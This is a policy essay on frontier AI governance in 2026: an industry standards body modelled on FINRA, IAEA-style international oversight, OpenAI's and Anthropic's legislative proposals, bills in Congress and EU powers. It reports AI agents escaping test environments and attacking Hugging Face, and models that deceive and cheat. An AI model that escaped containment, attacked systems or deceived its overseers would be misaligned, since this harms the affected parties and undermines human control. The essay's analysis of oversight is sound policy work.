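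OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details are less certain. The name, the launch date and the lack of government oversight come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) drew the list of tasks from later reports and noted that the body's enforcement powers were still undefined.

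### How the plan arose

On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading AI companies would pay for the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

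Amodei wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day.

The White House considered Hassabis's version. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials drafted an executive order, which two unnamed people described to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but it had stalled by late August because too few people inside the administration supported it.

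Mark Zuckerberg had also raised objections in a phone call with Trump that month. According to an unnamed White House official cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump made the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach. But Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg called Trump, and that industry would have run either of the regulators then under discussion. So the companies lost a federal supervisor, but the government had not been planning to run one itself.

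On September 12 Amodei made his public call for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

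He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In his essay, he asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Companies could keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

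The three companies were already in talks before Amodei's essay publicised the effort and called for coordinated testing and auditing, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By late September, the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people to run it. In early December, it was still unclear whether they would meet that schedule.

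By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for a law on frontier AI, which suggests that he doesn't think an industry body is enough.

### Writing the tests or running them

Hassabis wanted the standards body he proposed to test models itself. Under the plan reported in September, the Authority would set standards for tests and certify auditors, which could leave the testing to others. The companies have not said publicly which approach they prefer.

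A single team that tested every company's models could compare them directly and keep its best tests secret, but it would need a lot of computing power and scarce experts. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets.

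Certifying auditors is cheaper and spreads that risk, but it lets developers look for a lenient auditor. The Authority could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself. It could also retest some models at random. If auditors tested 20 models a year and the Authority retested three, a lenient audit would have a 15% chance of being checked. That seems a sensible compromise, since it would take far fewer staff than the Authority testing every model itself.

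Somebody has to decide what counts as passing a test, regardless of who runs it. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies not fund that decision. They would instead fund shared testing tools that any evaluator could use. A body that three developers set up and pay for would not follow this recommendation unless they found another source of money for its rule-writing.

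Incident reporting may be the most useful of the three tasks and the easiest to start. If a common rule had required OpenAI to tell other developers within a few days about the agent that reached the internet in late May, they could have checked their own systems for the same behaviour. They might also have asked how OpenAI was responding, seven weeks before OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's law requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, but not to one another.

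### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members' fees pay for it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, but federal law gives it most of its power. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so the trading app Robinhood could not resign and keep selling shares when FINRA fined it $57 million in 2021 and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more.

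The Standards Authority would lack nearly all of this:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join | Developers would choose whether to join |
| Access to evidence | Firms must hand over records, and their staff must testify | Only what members agree to give |
| Fines | FINRA can fine firms and individuals | None announced |
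| Expulsion | An expelled firm loses most of its business | An expelled developer could still release models |
| Federal supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Not announced |

One of FINRA's problems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, is "composition drift", in which a board's public members develop conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities. But the SEC can step in if FINRA neglects its job, and nobody would have that role over the Authority.

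The companies could replace some of the missing powers with a contract. Suppose each member deposited $2 billion with a neutral party and lost it if an arbitrator found that the member had released a model without the required tests. That penalty would be much larger than any American state can impose under its AI safety laws. Members would also have to give two years' notice before leaving, since otherwise they could resign the day before breaking a rule. The contract might be hard to defend in court, because rivals would be punishing one another for releasing products.

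### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

The developers already belong to two other bodies with similar-sounding aims. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research and develop best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used the Forum to share evidence of Chinese rivals copying their models' abilities.

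The Forum doesn't certify anyone or decide whether a model is fit for release, which probably explains why Meta was comfortable joining it even though Zuckerberg objected to a regulator.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, will turn international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check, according to OpenAI. For example, a standard might require developers to protect their model weights. The criteria could then specify who may copy the weights, how the company logs each copy and how often someone reviews the logs. A hospital buying a chatbot that runs one company's model in another's data centre could rely on assessments of both instead of commissioning its own.

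The three bodies could work together. The Forum's members might discover a new danger, the Authority could require tests for it, and Appia could specify what evidence an auditor needs. Only the Authority would require developers to do something they might not want to do, and how it would enforce those requirements is not settled.

### Competition law

In June, Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and consumers have since sued over the companies' talks about slowing down.

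*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and says safety talks can go ahead without one. This is a good point about testing. Standards bodies are common in American industry, and a 2004 federal law reduces the antitrust damages a standards body can face if it notifies the government and runs an open, balanced process. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, but an agreement on tests would still be much easier to defend than one on the pace of development.

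Developers who set up a standards body without the government would be in a weaker legal position. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct lines to two Texas securities firms without telling the firms why. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. Likewise, no federal agency would be able to review an AI standards body's decision to expel a developer.

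Congress could help. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July to exempt AI laboratories that share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the exemption is narrow. It might cover the Authority's incident reports, but probably not its power to set conditions for a release.

### Rules that suit the leaders

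Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agrees AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

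One precedent for this suspicion is a case the Supreme Court decided in 1982. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also held a post in the engineering society that wrote the safety code. He helped produce an official letter implying that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the leading company's sales staff used the letter to discourage the competitor's customers. The Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body would be open to the same abuse, since its experts would mostly come from the companies it judges.

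The cost of testing could also shut out newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 25% to one that took $20 million. Limiting the rules to frontier models would not exempt a newcomer that built one cheaply, though its model could be just as dangerous as more expensive ones. The Authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, so that Google paid most of the newcomer's bill.

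Amodei replied to the charge of self-interest in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. The companies could make his reply easier to believe by giving outsiders a majority on the Authority's board, as FINRA does.

### Companies that stay out or break the rules

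Not every developer wants to join. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Musk has supported a slowdown, but his company is not among the three founders. Chinese developers have little reason to accept rules written by their American competitors. Still, the Authority would do some good with three members, because they build many of the most capable models. If large customers and insurers refused to deal with uncertified developers, other developers might join to keep their customers and insurance.

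The enforcement problem applies to the founders too. Losing a certificate would not deter a company that expected recursive self-improvement to put it permanently ahead. The think tank Brookings argued after June's G7 summit that governments should accept the industry's offer of standards but make them enforceable. OpenAI, through Lehane, and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules, so they can fairly present the Authority as a start while Congress decides. But Congress may treat the Authority as a reason to delay binding rules.

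An industry body can sometimes discipline its own members. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it inspects and grades their plants. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year, the institute wrote to the utility's directors condemning its management, and the utility's two top executives soon left. The institute knew the plant well and its criticism had influence, but it was a federal agency that had ordered the reactors shut down.

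## Oversight by governments and an international body

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the reactors at Peach Bottom because federal law gave it that power. OpenAI's leaders have argued since 2023 that superintelligence will probably need an overseer with similar authority over developers everywhere. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

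Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described an international authority that would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, an early version of the limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

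### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The IAEA gets its strongest powers from treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the country's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so even a small gap in the accounts matters. Countries that also accept the Additional Protocol must open other sites to inspectors, usually with 24 hours' notice.

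The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't force its way into a building, and it leaves licensing and closing reactors to national regulators. If a country refuses an inspection, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The international authority OpenAI has proposed could restrict the deployment of AI systems, so it would need more power than the IAEA has.

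The nuclear treaty is also less strict with the most heavily armed countries. The five that it recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect almost every country except the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

### Chips and model weights

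AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that make oversight easier. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a major training site is hard to hide. The 2023 post suggested tracking computing power and energy use for this reason.

Inspectors can learn little about how chips are used by counting them, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders have little view of what happens inside a data centre. Inspectors would need records of training runs and probably access to the models.

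A threshold based on computing power would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to cover the same ability. The 2023 post said that stopping superintelligence would be so hard partly because of falling costs, and that it would take something like a global surveillance regime. Enforcing a limit on every developer would require at least some of that surveillance.

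Model weights are even harder to track. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which someone could copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so inspectors couldn't detect it by looking for missing material, as they can with stolen plutonium. They would therefore have their best chance of tracking a model during training, while the chips are in a few known places and nobody outside the developer has the weights.

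### OpenAI's blueprint for federal law

In 2023 OpenAI also wanted strong national rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models. That May, Altman told a Senate committee he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences.

Three years later, OpenAI proposed much weaker control over releases. Its June 2, 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require CAISI to test the most capable models before their public release. But CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments".

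If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and recommended better filters, the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. CAISI could not stop it from releasing the model with the old filters. The blueprint calls for "appropriate safeguards" and enforceable penalties, so another authority might punish the developer afterwards. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Congress could make the process ineffective by underfunding CAISI.

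The blueprint is better at giving the government information about developers. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' progress towards recursive self-improvement, their internal use of highly capable models and their monitoring. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit and would get no blanket protection from liability. OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to handle this work, while the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

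In exchange, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the document highly reasonable but worried about this trade because states would lose the power to act on frontier risks, while federal officials might enforce the new rules selectively or not at all, and Congress might never revisit the subject. He thought million-dollar fines were far too small and doubted that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own.

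There are reasons not to give CAISI the veto. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the blueprint because civilian, mostly unclassified testing would not turn into a licensing system. A young agency will make mistakes, and an administration could use a veto to punish a company it disliked. Letting companies appeal quickly to a court would address both problems while still allowing the government to stop a dangerous model.

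The federal government can already hold back models, though in a less orderly way. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, SiliconANGLE reported, and OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved. Mowshowitz expected officials to step in after a sufficiently alarming evaluation, whether or not Congress had authorised it. If he is right, leaving the veto out of the law would mostly remove the rules for blocking a model.

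### From a US-led forum to the Security Council

In the *Financial Times* on July 1, Altman proposed an American-led international forum to set standards and analyse risks impartially. He said it could govern the laboratories and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Access is a real incentive for a country that depends on American models, but a much weaker one for China, which builds its own, or for a developer that already owns the technology.

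In September, OpenAI became more explicit about slowing down AI development. Lehane promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated September 21, called for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, along with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. It argued that the United States should lead.

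Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that people would stay in control of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

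This goes well beyond the blueprint, which would let a company release a model that did badly in its evaluation. Taken literally, this might stop much of the industry's current work. Paul Christiano had put the risk over the next year alone at 4%.

The proposal also lacked the support of the United States, which was supposed to lead. The day before Altman spoke, Trump told the UN that the country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). ABC News also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their first calls to pace frontier AI development.

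### The three routes Altman described to staff

In October, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees about three possible ways to govern superintelligence. The Information reported on the meeting on October 19, citing two people familiar with it, and Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese.

Altman preferred an international regulator like the IAEA. Another possibility was to merge the main AI laboratories, or at least have them do frontier research through a single institution that would supply models to participating countries. He called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who had suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, years earlier. In the last scenario, which he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, figuratively by melting their chips. Altman said he thought this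 was a very bad idea. Yudkowsky had used burning the world's AI chips to illustrate how drastic an intervention might have to be, but had said he was not proposing it.

A merger would end the race between its members, but it would concentrate more power in one institution, and Google and OpenAI would have to agree on who ran it. An international body like the IAEA would spread power more widely, but rival governments would have to cooperate. Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which option to support. He also told staff that the company could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate, so even the option he preferred would not slow OpenAI in the meantime.

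### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI did in its blueprint. Eight days after the blueprint came out, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) called this "a sharply different answer" to the question of who decides.

A later draft that Anthropic gave to American legislators would go further, according to Huxiu's account of The Information's reporting. It would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. It would also require companies to have independent safety assessments at least twice a year. On October 19, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to propose a policy on the pace of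 AI research or explain why it would not.

Hassabis's July plan for a standards body falls between the two, because the body would get a veto only after a voluntary period. He did not specify how long that period would last.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have been willing to give the government the veto that OpenAI left out. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would grant a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

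The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. In July the two representatives introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* highlighted its independent audits and transparency reports. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, this version allowed a model's development or deployment to be suspended and took precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

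By December 4 there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law. They compare with the developers' proposals as follows:

| Proposal | Federal power over a dangerous model | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
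| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluates and recommends, but cannot block | Overrides state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's later draft | The Commerce Department can intervene in training or use | Independent assessments at least twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | The regulator can block it | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The regulator can block it | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
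| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The regulator can block it and the government can require slower growth in capabilities | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act requires developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator could only block releases, models would go out by default whenever it was too slow or understaffed to review them. Requiring approval prevents this, but it could delay harmless models for months.

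Of the three, Transformer describes only the SAFE AI Act as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it comes closest to putting OpenAI's November proposal into law. It would also help oversee models that a company uses only internally, since government evaluators could monitor them before any release. But it had only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

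### What the European Union can already do

The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold based on computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the Act to demand documents from a model's developer and, if necessary, access to the model's source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

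Judged by the four questions for any check on a company, the Commission has good access, real power over sales and its own means of enforcement, and developers cannot choose a friendlier regulator. It has much less power over what happens in a Californian data centre before a model goes on sale.

July's attack on Hugging Face may test that limit. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. If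 the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after the stage at which several of the worst known incidents occurred.

### The call by 21 countries

In September a group of governments asked for international oversight. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders or ministers of 20 countries (21 by the next day) and the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds.

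Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the statement doesn't suggest that it could stop the model. This is closer to what the IAEA does than to the authority OpenAI described in 2023.

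Britain, France and Japan did join a follow-up. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed it on November 9, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Cohere signed too, although its chief executive had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

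The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. These promises are useful because they cover work that release rules miss. But companies have to support external evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration contains no penalty. The governments and companies agreed only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help and what it might cover.

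### Asking for rules they can live with

Critics suspect that developers publicly ask for regulation but favour rules that would barely restrain them. OpenAI's blueprint is good evidence for this suspicion. The company once favoured licences that a government could revoke, but by 2026 it wanted an evaluator that could not refuse approval, a deadline that favoured the developer, and an end to state laws on the same risks. Its calls for an international authority have been bolder, but they place little burden on the company while the US government rejects the idea.

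The blueprint also asked companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not deployed, so the rule might well not have covered the attack. By September, Lehane wanted developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems a model broke into during development or evaluation. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI probably would not have supported these measures if it wanted only comfortable rules, although it also had a reputation to repair after July.

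The critics' suspicion is harder to apply to Anthropic, which has asked for a government veto over its own products. Anthropic may expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals, but the government could still block its products if it failed. The suspicion therefore fits OpenAI's June blueprint much better than developers in general.

OpenAI's November statement is the best argument against its blueprint. A rule that developers must prove their safeguards before passing a threshold requires someone who can refuse developers whose evidence is poor, and the blueprint withholds that power from CAISI. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that materially raised the safety bar, but he did not name a bill. Endorsing a bill that included this veto would require some sacrifice from the company and show that it accepts being told to stop.
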